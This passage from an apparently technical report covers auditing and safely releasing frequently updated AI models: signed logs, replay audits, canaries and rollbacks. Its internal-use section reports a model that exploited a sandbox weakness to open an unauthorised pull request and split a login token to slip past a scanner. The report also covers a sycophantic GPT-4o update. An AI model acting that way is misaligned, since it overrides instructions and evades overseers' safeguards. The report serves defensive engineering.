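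A certificate may be used before it is added to the log, as long as the log's operator has signed a promise to add it within a set time. A bad certificate can therefore be in use for up to twice that time before anyone can audit it. A weekly release doesn't need this delay, so the servers that run the assistant can refuse to load any checkpoint without an inclusion proof for its approval.

However, an operator can get around both kinds of proof by keeping two ledgers. Suppose a developer's staff see a ledger with 19 failed candidates and one success, while the regulator sees one with only the success. Each ledger is internally consistent, so every proof works for both groups. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that users have to trust each log's operator. If readers compare the signed roots they have received, two different roots for the same number of entries prove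 that the operator cheated, but the specification doesn't define how readers should make this comparison.

One solution is to have outside witnesses sign the roots. Each witness remembers the last root it signed. When the ledger grows, the operator sends the new root with a consistency proof. The witness checks the proof, adds the time and signs the root. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

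Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. Two conflicting ledgers would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both, but a release would be delayed if two witnesses were offline. A regulator, an audit firm and a university could act as witnesses without seeing anything confidential, because witnesses receive only hashes and the number of entries.

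The witnesses' timestamps also show that events happened in the recorded order. Without them, a developer could run the tests first, then write both the candidate and results entries with false times.

For most pipelines, a signed log with witnesses is enough, and a blockchain adds nothing useful. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with a procedure for agreeing on the next entry. This procedure is useful when many parties write entries and none accepts another as the operator. In a delayed pipeline, the developer writes all the entries, and the witnesses establish that all readers see the same ones. Like a signed log, a blockchain can't guarantee that an entry is true. It might be justified if several rival companies trained a shared model and couldn't agree on who should run the log.

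### Signing the model files

Existing tools for signing model files could supply part of such a ledger. In April 2025, members of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software, released a model-signing library (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). These members worked at Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. That June, OpenSSF promoted a specification for model signatures and credited contributors from Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Red Hat, among others (OpenSSF, 2025).

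According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the library hashes every file in a model and writes the hashes into a manifest. The developer then signs the manifest. OpenSSF says the library works with models of any format and size, and is useful because the team that deploys a model often didn't train it and needs to know that the files haven't changed on the way.

The library accepts ordinary keys, but the project recommends Sigstore, a free service for signing software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training program proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, so there is no long-lived key to steal. The signature and certificate then go into a public transparency log. If someone monitors the log, the company can find out when a rogue employee signs an unapproved model in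 its name.

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, was still labelled an alpha version. A signature covers only the finished files. It shows which identity signed them, but not what data the developer used or which tests the model failed.

Frameworks for recording a model's origins are less developed. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, can describe which model came from which. In a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif notes that neither format offers a cryptographic way to verify those descriptions. Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to each of the model's outputs, but this is one person's draft and not a standard.

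### A true record and a good update

A ledger can show that nobody has altered the record of an update, but not that the record is true or that the update is good, since a bad update can be recorded accurately.

Suppose a developer secretly trains a candidate on the holdout questions, then writes a data manifest that leaves them out. The hashes, signatures and witnesses will preserve the false manifest, but finding the lie requires other evidence. The ledger still has some value, since the developer can't quietly change the manifest later and named people have signed it.

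Suppose instead that the manifest is accurate but 250 of the items it lists are poisoned. An auditor who repeats the training exactly will get the same poisoned model. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explicitly excludes this case from what its audit can catch, so screening and testing have to deal with it.

### Checking the record by repeating the training

The most direct way to check a training record is to repeat the training and compare the results, but honest repetitions can differ. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics chips add many numbers in parallel, so the order can vary. *OVIG* (2026), a system in which a committee repeats parts of a training run,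 lists the device, its low-level software and the order of addition among the reasons that honest results differ.

An auditor can accept results that are close enough, but a dishonest trainer can then deviate slightly without being caught. Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, has this problem. The trainer saves intermediate checkpoints, and the verifier repeats the stretches of training that changed the weights most. In 2023, Fang and colleagues criticised the scheme in *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*. Xia and colleagues summarise the problem by saying that a trainer can keep each deviation within the permitted tolerance while the deviations add up.

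*SciCheck* (2026) adds statistical checks on the whole record. A trainer who skipped part of the work might fill the gap by copying an earlier stretch of genuine snapshots. Real training never repeats a stretch of snapshots, so SciCheck compares each snapshot with the one taken exactly one pass through the data earlier. Adding a little noise to the copies defeats this check, so the system also spot-checks saved checkpoints.

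ReplayAudit removes the tolerance by making training deterministic, so that an honest repetition matches in every bit. During training, the provider records a hash for every step and saves a full checkpoint every few steps. Each checkpoint includes the weights, the optimiser state and the random number generator state, because all three affect the next step. The provider then seals the record before the auditor draws random steps to check. For each of these, the auditor restarts from the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeats the training up to that step.

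Xia and colleagues tried this on a 100-step fine-tuning run of a model with 7 billion parameters. They falsified the reported loss at step 19 and the reported update size at step 35, and skipped the update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted seven, and stopped at step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but repeating the step produced 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Separate checks caught the other two faults. In further tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly.

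For 7-billion-parameter models, the whole procedure added 13% to 50% to training time, depending on the length of the texts. Nearly all of that came from the deterministic calculations, while the recording added less than 1%. Accuracy on new text hardly changed. The auditor needs the same type of chip and the same software as the provider, as well as access to the weights and data.

Checking a few random steps can easily miss a small deception. Ten random checks of a 200-step run have a 5% chance of including a single false step, and a 41% chance of including at least one if ten steps are false. Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by favouring steps with unusual losses or update sizes. In a 100-step run with five steps trained at four times the agreed learning rate, their method needed 12 checks instead of 37 for a 90% chance of selecting a false step, and the audit took about half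 the time. When the deception was five skipped updates, the method needed 46 checks and took 38% more time than random sampling. They also chose these check counts knowing where the false steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't, so plain random sampling seems the safer default.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the auditor's work by doing most of the checking during training. Its software takes a small fingerprint of the weights after every update, adds it to a signed chain, and immediately reruns a random 1% of updates. For models of up to 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The system almost always detected added, removed and substituted data when the amounts were large enough to count as meaningful poisoning.

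However, the attacks in those tests were spread evenly over the run. With batches of 32, a trainer could fit 250 undeclared examples into eight updates, and a check that repeats 1% of updates would include at least one of those eight only about 8% of the time. The system also assumes that the trainer can't forge or modify the signing program, even though the program runs on the trainer's own machine, protected by deliberately hard-to-read code. This assumption seems more reasonable for a company checking its own teams than for a regulator checking the company.

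A method that takes less compute looks for traces of the data in the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed it in 2023 as a way to prove what a model was trained on. Liu and Sharma explain that a model briefly fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, so a series of checkpoints can show whether training used the declared data in roughly the declared order. But finding the declared data doesn't rule out the addition of other data, which is how poisoning is usually done. When Liu and Sharma added undeclared sequences, the method couldn't reliably detect them.

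For a weekly fine-tuning run, the auditor may be able to repeat the whole run instead of sampling steps. This roughly doubles the training compute but checks every step, and it can happen after release so users don't have to wait.

### Proving the training without showing it

To repeat the training, an auditor must see the developer's weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it proves cryptographically that a calculation was correct and reveals nothing else about the inputs. Anyone can check the proof quickly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before.

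Several groups have measured the computing resources these proofs require. The earliest practical system, by Garg and colleagues, covered logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Kaizen and ZKAudit extended such proofs to image classifiers, and Confidential-DPproof certifies that training followed a particular privacy method. With ZKAudit, the developer first proves that the committed weights came from the committed data, and auditors can later request a proof of any other calculation on them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves only the changes to an adapter, which greatly reduces the computation. The figures below for the other systems come from Liang and colleagues, who collected the published measurements and reran Garg's system.

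| System | What it proves | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training | Logistic regression, 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, plus an hour of preparation | 30 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One training step | Image classifier, 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes | 0.006 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step | Image classifier, 10 million | 15 minutes | 0.13 seconds |
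| Confidential-DPproof | Private training | Logistic regression, 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* | One step on 2,048 tokens | Adapter for a language model | 17–31 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A test result on 512 tokens | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

At Kaizen's rate, proving 3,000 training steps would take about a month, even for a model hundreds of times smaller than a small language model. The adapter method is closer to practical. A weekly batch of 100,000 items, each 500 tokens long, would contain 50 million tokens, or about 24,400 steps of 2,048 tokens. Proving those steps on one machine would take roughly five to nine days, which may or may not fit a weekly schedule.

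The system that Liang and colleagues built instead proves that a committed checkpoint achieved a stated result on the auditor's test sequences, but it proves nothing about how the developer trained the checkpoint. This suits the ledger because a gate's decision depends on the test results. Proving took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, so a 1,000-case test would take about 36 hours if every case needs its own proof. The 131 seconds is a sum of separate measurements of the model's components on artificial inputs. It excludes the time to commit to the weights, which is two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models. The method also needs a score that a formula can calculate, such as the probability the model assigns to a correct answer, so it can't prove that a person or an AI judge graded an open-ended answer fairly.

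An auditor who is allowed to see the weights needs none of this, because they can rerun the tests on the checkpoint whose hash is in the ledger.

### Deleting data from a permanent record

A permanent ledger conflicts with a person's right to have their data deleted. Keeping only hashes in the ledger removes most of the problem, but people can still guess short inputs. A ten-digit phone number has 10 billion possible values, and a single modern graphics card can hash them all in under a minute, so anyone with the hash of a phone number can recover the number.

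A salted commitment prevents this. Before hashing an item, the developer adds a long random number, the salt:

commitment = H(salt, item)

The salt stays with the item in ordinary storage. ReplayAudit uses 32-byte salts, which have too many possible values for anyone to try them all. When a user asks for deletion, the developer erases both the item and its salt. The ledger keeps the 32-byte commitment, so its chain and proofs still work, but nobody can use the commitment to test a guess about the item. Each item needs its own salt, because erasing a salt shared across a batch would make every other item in the batch impossible to verify. For 5.2 million items a year, the salts take up about 166 megabytes.

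Erasing the salt is only a partial answer, because the developer has to erase it from backups too, and whether the remaining commitment still counts as personal data is a legal question. Free text is a greater risk than hashes because an approver might mention a customer by name when explaining a decision, so the decision entry contains only a hash of the reasons, which should also be salted. None of these steps removes the deleted item's influence on the model's weights.

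Deletion also makes the training harder to check, since an auditor can't repeat a step without all its data. Suppose a run trains on a batch of 100,000 items in 3,125 steps, with a checkpoint every five steps, and users later delete 0.1% of the items (100). The deletions would affect about 15% of the 625 stretches between checkpoints, and the auditor could no longer repeat those in full. So the auditor should repeat the training within a few weeks, before many deletion requests arrive, and record the signed result in the ledger.

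A dishonest developer could also delete evidence of a fault and claim that users had requested it. Each deletion should be recorded in a new ledger entry that gives the date and the item's position in the manifest but no personal details. If users normally delete one item in 1,000 and one batch loses a third of its items just before an audit, the auditor has good reason to ask why.

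## Releasing in stages and rolling back

A ledger can prove that a candidate passed its gate, but the gate covers only the failures that somebody thought to test. To find others, the developer has to release the candidate to users, starting with a few. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) defines four successive states for an update: candidate, audit-passed, canary and committed. An update that passes its tests becomes permanent only if it also meets criteria, fixed in advance, during limited live use. Lonkar simulated the statistical tests but not the live stages, so the case for live stages rests mostly on engineering experience.

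### Internal use

Employees usually try a candidate first. They give it longer and messier tasks than a test set contains, often with real files and tools. Its mistakes can therefore have real consequences, so internal use is itself a deployment.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when a sandbox (a closed computing environment) blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions called for a pull request, a proposed code change on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then opened the pull request. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token into two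 disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this, and the company paused internal access. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the outcome is not. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user.

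Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low in severity. It gives no figures and notes that a replay may not reproduce the original action. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention. The pause worked because few people had access and someone was watching them, so a developer should limit and monitor internal use from the first day.

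### Shadow runs

Employees are too few and too different from the public to cover everything users ask. A shadow run gives the candidate the real mix of requests but hides its replies from users, so nobody acts on a bad one. In the running example, copying 10% of traffic gives 100,000 conversations a day.

A developer can get similar information from stored conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Across several GPT-5 releases, they compared this method with tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. OpenAI now uses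 the method in its pre-release reviews, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

For GPT-5.4, though, replay was no better overall than assuming that no rate would change. Among rates that changed by less than half, its estimate was closer in only three of nine categories. Most weekly updates will probably change most rates by less than half, so replay seems more useful for spotting an unexpected jump than for confirming that nothing has changed. It can also miss a jump, as when it predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of reward hacking per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially tools whose results depend on outside conditions.

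This problem is worse for agents, because their actions change what happens next. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program. The incumbent edits one file and the user replies, "That broke the login page." The candidate would have edited a different file, so the user's reply doesn't apply to its edit. The developer can test the candidate's next step from the incumbent's position, but can't see from this where the candidate's own choices would lead. If the two versions have a 5% chance of choosing differently at each step, they will diverge in 64% of 20-step tasks.

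If the shadow candidate acted for real, customers would get two emails or two charges. It could act in a copy of the environment instead, but the copy can't supply the replies of real people. Even the same agent rarely repeats the same sequence of actions when it is rerun. *Chronicle* (2026) lists causes including random variation in the model's output, changes in outside data, and steps that run again after an error.

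*TactiNavi* (2026), which describes an AI coach for a video game, shows how recorded data can hide a difference between two versions of a system. The coach received the same strategies either as prose or with explicit conditions for when each applied. On recorded turns, the two versions scored 82.5% and 82.0%. When the player's situation changed, the gap grew to 7.6 points.

For an agent that can alter records or trigger outside processes, a useful intermediate stage is to have a person approve each action before it takes effect. The candidate then receives the results of its own actions, and the approver can block harmful ones.

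### Canary releases and the rule of three

In a canary release, ordinary users read and respond to the candidate's replies for the first time. This can reveal advice that fails when someone follows it, or a misunderstanding that grows over several turns.

At 1% of traffic, the candidate handles 10,000 conversations a day. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day (1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000) and a 95% chance of appearing within three days. On average, it affects three users in those three days, compared with 300 if everyone had received the candidate at once.

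A canary that runs without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. The earlier formula for the chance of missing a failure, (1 − p)^n, is about e^(−np) when p is small, and this equals 5% when np is about 3. So if n cases contain no failures, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three. Three days without failures, or 30,000 conversations, put the rate below 1 in 10,000 at that confidence level, which still allows up to 100 failures a day after full release.

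People who monitor drug safety use the same rule for side effects that a trial didn't find. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 3% of the canary's conversations are in German, three days without a failure include only 900 of them, so the failure rate in German could be as high as 1 in 300. The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true rate may well be far lower.

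A staged release can catch a failure only if the failure occurs and is detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before accepting a report of no harm. A crash is obvious, but a user who gets a wrong answer about a medicine may never find out that it was wrong. If monitoring detected only one failure in five, the actual number of failures would be five times the number recorded.

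| Failure rate | Chance it occurs in the canary, 1 day | Chance it occurs, 3 days | Chance anyone recognises it, 3 days | Failures a day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 95% | 45% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 26% | 6% | 10 |

With this monitoring, the limit becomes 15/n, so matching the assurance of three clean days would take 15 clean days. Having people read a sample of conversations may improve the odds of catching a problem more than running the canary longer.

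The calculation treats conversations as independent. If 2,000 people account for most of the 10,000 conversations, a fault that depends on the user's circumstances has far fewer chances to appear. Some faults also take time to appear. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers, recommends that a canary last at least as long as one unit of work. If an agent's task takes two days, a one-day canary will contain no finished tasks. The guide also advises against running several canaries at once, because their effects can get mixed up.

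The developer has to measure the candidate and the incumbent separately. Suppose users complain about 2% of the incumbent's conversations and 3% of the candidate's. At 1% of traffic, the candidate raises the overall rate only from 2% to 2.01%, which is too small a change to notice on a dashboard for the whole service. A 30-minute canary can also fail because of errors that happened before it began, if it is judged on errors over the past hour.

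For agents, the developer can limit permissions as well as traffic, for example by allowing the candidate to read files but not send messages. Lonkar adds that the candidate must not modify itself during the canary, because people would then be monitoring a version that had never passed the gate.

### Randomised comparison and full release

A small canary release reveals large problems, but detecting small changes in average behaviour requires a larger randomised comparison, often called an A/B test. The developer randomly assigns users to the candidate or the incumbent over the same period. Comparing this week's figures with last week's is much less reliable, because people use an assistant differently at weekends, during exams or after a news event.

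Suppose the candidate raises complaints from 2% to 2.2% of conversations. Detecting this increase four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, takes about 81,000 conversations in each group. A group with 1% of traffic would need eight days to reach that number, and a group with 10% would need less than one. The weekly example allows four days, so the developer could run the canary for three days and the larger comparison on the fourth.

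Assigning each person to one version is better than assigning individual conversations. If someone uses both versions, the candidate's answers may change what they ask the incumbent, and the two groups are no longer separate.

Full release then reveals faults that appear only under heavy load and failures too rare to show up in the earlier stages. But once everyone has the candidate, no users remain on the previous version for comparison. Keeping a random 1% of users on that version for a few weeks preserves the comparison, though those users wait longer for any improvement.

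### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All these comparisons depend on measuring the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after the update did well in offline tests and a randomised comparison. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

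The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so the new reward probably added to the problem. Memory also made it worse in some cases.

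The offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk before. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no sycophancy test. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to release the update.

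The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored the results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. Some users had the faulty model for about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published the same week. In it, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

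OpenAI then changed its process so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a release, even if the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. The company promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it now plans to announce even small changes and list their known limitations.

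Adding users to the A/B test would probably not have helped, because thumbs-up ratings were both part of the new training reward and one of the test's measures. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on both the reward and the test. Two gates that rely on the same AI judge have a similar weakness. A more direct test would give the model the same question from two people with opposite opinions and count how often it agrees with both.

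The testers' unease is harder to turn into a rule. If any tester could veto a release because of a vague impression, many good updates would never reach users. One compromise is to let any tester pause the release for two days while someone writes a test for the behaviour that seems wrong. The developer should also test the combined update, as OpenAI did, but pay particular attention to behaviours that several of the changes could push in the same direction.

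### Faults that appear after approval

A model can also get worse after approval without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had repeated problems while others had none.

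The second fault began on 25 August, when a configuration error occasionally made the models put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers or make obvious mistakes in code. The third appeared after engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem that required it. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips. This fault sometimes discarded the most likely next token, and it could appear or disappear depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

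Anthropic already used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and small canary groups. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' reports were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, but the fix took another two weeks to reach every platform. It has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run tests continuously on the live system.

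Testing the live system with a few hundred questions a night wouldn't have found the routing fault early, because a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect about four questions in 500. A better check is to log which checkpoint and server settings produced each reply, then compare them with the ones the request should have used. A misrouted request would then appear as a mismatch, and nobody would need to judge the quality of the answer.

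Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the coding tool to three changes around the model.

| Change | Effect | Live | Removed or fixed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | Users found the tool less intelligent | 4 March | 34 days |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned to an idle session | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the model seemed forgetful | 26 March | 15 days |
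| A prompt instruction to write shorter replies | Worse code | 16 April | 4 days |

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. The prompt instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop only when engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

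Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version, because they learn little about that version by using a different one. It is also adding gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that might make the model less capable. Default settings and server changes therefore belong in the developer's risk tiers, along with prompts and weights.

With weekly releases, a server fault will often coincide with a new checkpoint, and staff may wrongly blame the checkpoint. Keeping some users on the old checkpoint as a control group helps staff find the cause. If complaints rise equally in both groups, the cause is probably something they share, which restoring the old weights won't fix.

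### Preparing a rollback

The GPT-4o rollback took a day even though OpenAI knew which version it wanted to restore. In the weekly example, a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 would harm about 100 more people during a 24-hour rollback and about four during a one-hour rollback. The speed of a rollback depends mostly on decisions the developer makes before the release.

The developer first sets the triggers for a rollback. If the incumbent gets complaints in 2% of conversations, a canary of 10,000 conversations a day should produce about 200 complaints, with a typical variation of 14. A limit of 245 would cause a false alarm about once in 1,500 days. It would almost always catch a candidate with a 3% complaint rate, but a candidate with a 2.2% rate would exceed it only about one day in 20, so the larger comparison is still needed to detect increases that small. For severe harms,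 such as revealing someone's private data, one confirmed case should be enough to trigger a rollback. If staff check the numbers continuously, they need either fixed limits like these or an anytime-valid test.

The engineer on call can already restore the previous version without asking anyone, but needs the rollback triggers in writing. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* says that monitoring becomes useless without a plan for reacting to what it finds.

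During a 1% canary, rollback is easy because the old system still serves everyone else. After full release, the fastest option is to keep a complete copy of the old system running so engineers can redirect traffic to it. Google calls this blue/green deployment and notes that it takes twice the resources, which would be very expensive for a large model. A developer could keep the copy at full capacity for the first two days, then reduce it to a smaller capacity that can be expanded within an hour.

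Restoring the checkpoint alone may not bring back the old behaviour. Lonkar would store the earlier configuration together with its tool versions, routing settings and information about its memory format. The developer should also rehearse the rollback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, a textbook that covers AI controllers for networks, puts full deployment last, after tests of rollback and monitoring.

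Memory can make an otherwise simple rollback fail. Suppose the new version of an assistant stores a user's preferences as a table, but the old version can read only sentences. After a rollback, the old version would ignore or misread any preferences saved since the update. One remedy is to spread the change over two releases. The first release can read both formats but still writes sentences. The second starts writing tables, so the developer can roll back to the first without losing any preferences.

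The notes may also contain the fault. A sycophantic version might record that a user's risky business plan is excellent, and the restored model would then rely on that note. The developer could restore a copy of the memory from before the release, but users would lose every correct note made since. Labeling each note with the version that wrote it is better, because staff can then hide the suspect notes after a rollback, check them and restore the good ones.

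### What remains after a rollback

Rollback changes what the assistant does next, but it can't recall an email or undo what someone did on bad advice. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request that its long-horizon model had opened without permission. By then, several people had seen its method for training a small model faster and used it in their own entries. Six successive record-setting entries cited the method, and Claude Opus 4.7, another company's model, also built on it. This did little harm because the method was useful, but a leaked password would have spread just as easily.

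Some actions have a compensating action, such as refunding a payment or sending a correction. The developer should list these compensating actions before release and require a person's approval for any action without one. The log also needs to show which version took each action so that staff know whom to contact.

The bad version's replies, and the ratings users gave them, also go into the buffer. If the developer trains on them, the next candidate may learn the fault that caused the rollback. A sycophantic model's data would be especially misleading, because users could have rated many of its worst replies highly.

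The hold gives the developer a chance to prevent this. If users had the GPT-4o update for about five days, a seven-day hold would have kept all the resulting data out of training until the rollback was complete. The hold is less effective when a problem takes longer to discover. Suppose the candidate serves 1% of traffic for three days, 10% on the fourth and all traffic after that, and the developer rolls it back after 12 days. By then, users have had about 8.1 million conversations with the candidate. The latest 7 million are still in the buffer, but the other 1.1 million have passed the seven-day limit and may already be in a training set.

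The data manifest needs to list the version that produced each reply, so that staff can find the bad version's replies, remove the affected items, and identify every candidate that trained on them. Staff also need to discard any candidate that started from the bad checkpoint's weights, even if its own data were clean. Training resumes from the last checkpoint that neither the bad version nor its data influenced.

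Some data from those 12 days is still usable. A user's question may be sound even if the answer was bad, and the programmer's correction about the removed function would still be right. Staff can screen such items again without the bad version's replies and ratings. They can also turn confirmed failures into test cases, as OpenAI did after pausing its long-horizon model. The rest must stay out of every later training run, including the full refit every 13 weeks, which would otherwise bring the rejected data back.

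## What waiting costs in speed and capability

Every stage of the pipeline adds time between a user's correction and the release of a model that has learned from it. The weekly example took at least 13 days. A faster schedule, with a hold of three days instead of seven, might look like this (the figures are again illustrative).

| Stage | Hours | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 72 | 72 |
| Screening | 6 | 78 |
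| Training | 12 | 90 |
| Tests | 24 | 114 |
| Canary at 1% of traffic | 72 | 186 |
| Wider release | 24 | 210 |

The total is 8.75 days, or 1.25 weeks. If training starts only once a week, an item also waits an average of 3.5 days for the next run. The shorter hold also lets more false successes into training.

If an outdated answer appears in one conversation in 10,000, it will appear in about 875 conversations during those 8.75 days, compared with about 21 during a five-hour loop.

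Screening, training and tests take 42 of the 210 hours, so doing them twice as fast would cut the total by 10%. During the other 168 hours, the developer is mostly waiting for people to revert an edit, reveal a poisoning campaign or run into a fault, and more chips can't speed this up. Serving the candidate to 3% of users for one day would produce the same 30,000 canary conversations in a third of the time, but it would miss faults that take two or three days to appear.

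### Cursor's five-hour loop

The best-documented fast loop is for Cursor's coding agent, Composer. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours, or 1/42 of the schedule above. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. One suite, CursorBench, consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. These tests act as a gate, but they have to finish within hours, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the pass rule or say how many candidates fail.

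Cursor reports three results from A/B testing with Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error. They are some evidence that learning from live use helps, but they don't compare the five-hour loop with a slower one, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the loop's speed.

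An earlier loop was faster still. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how Cursor trained Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Each round, in which Cursor released a checkpoint and gathered enough user responses to train its successor, lasted 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is

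0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by suggesting only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

Tab is unusually well suited to fast learning because users accept or reject a suggestion almost at once and a bad one does little harm. When an assistant gives advice about medicines, the outcome takes longer to find out and a mistake does more harm. A fast loop can also spread reward hacking quickly, as Composer's loop could have done.

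Cursor may still run the loop, but there seems to have been no public confirmation since spring 2026. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, recorded a few weeks after Composer 2 launched in March 2026, Cursor's Federico Cassano said the company was updating the model from live use every few hours. In May, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described training on synthetic tasks and written hints but didn't mention live learning. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August, according to Cursor (2026), and has since put its own models into the product. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer supplementary training run and model-generated examples. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November.

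### Why fresh data make learning steadier

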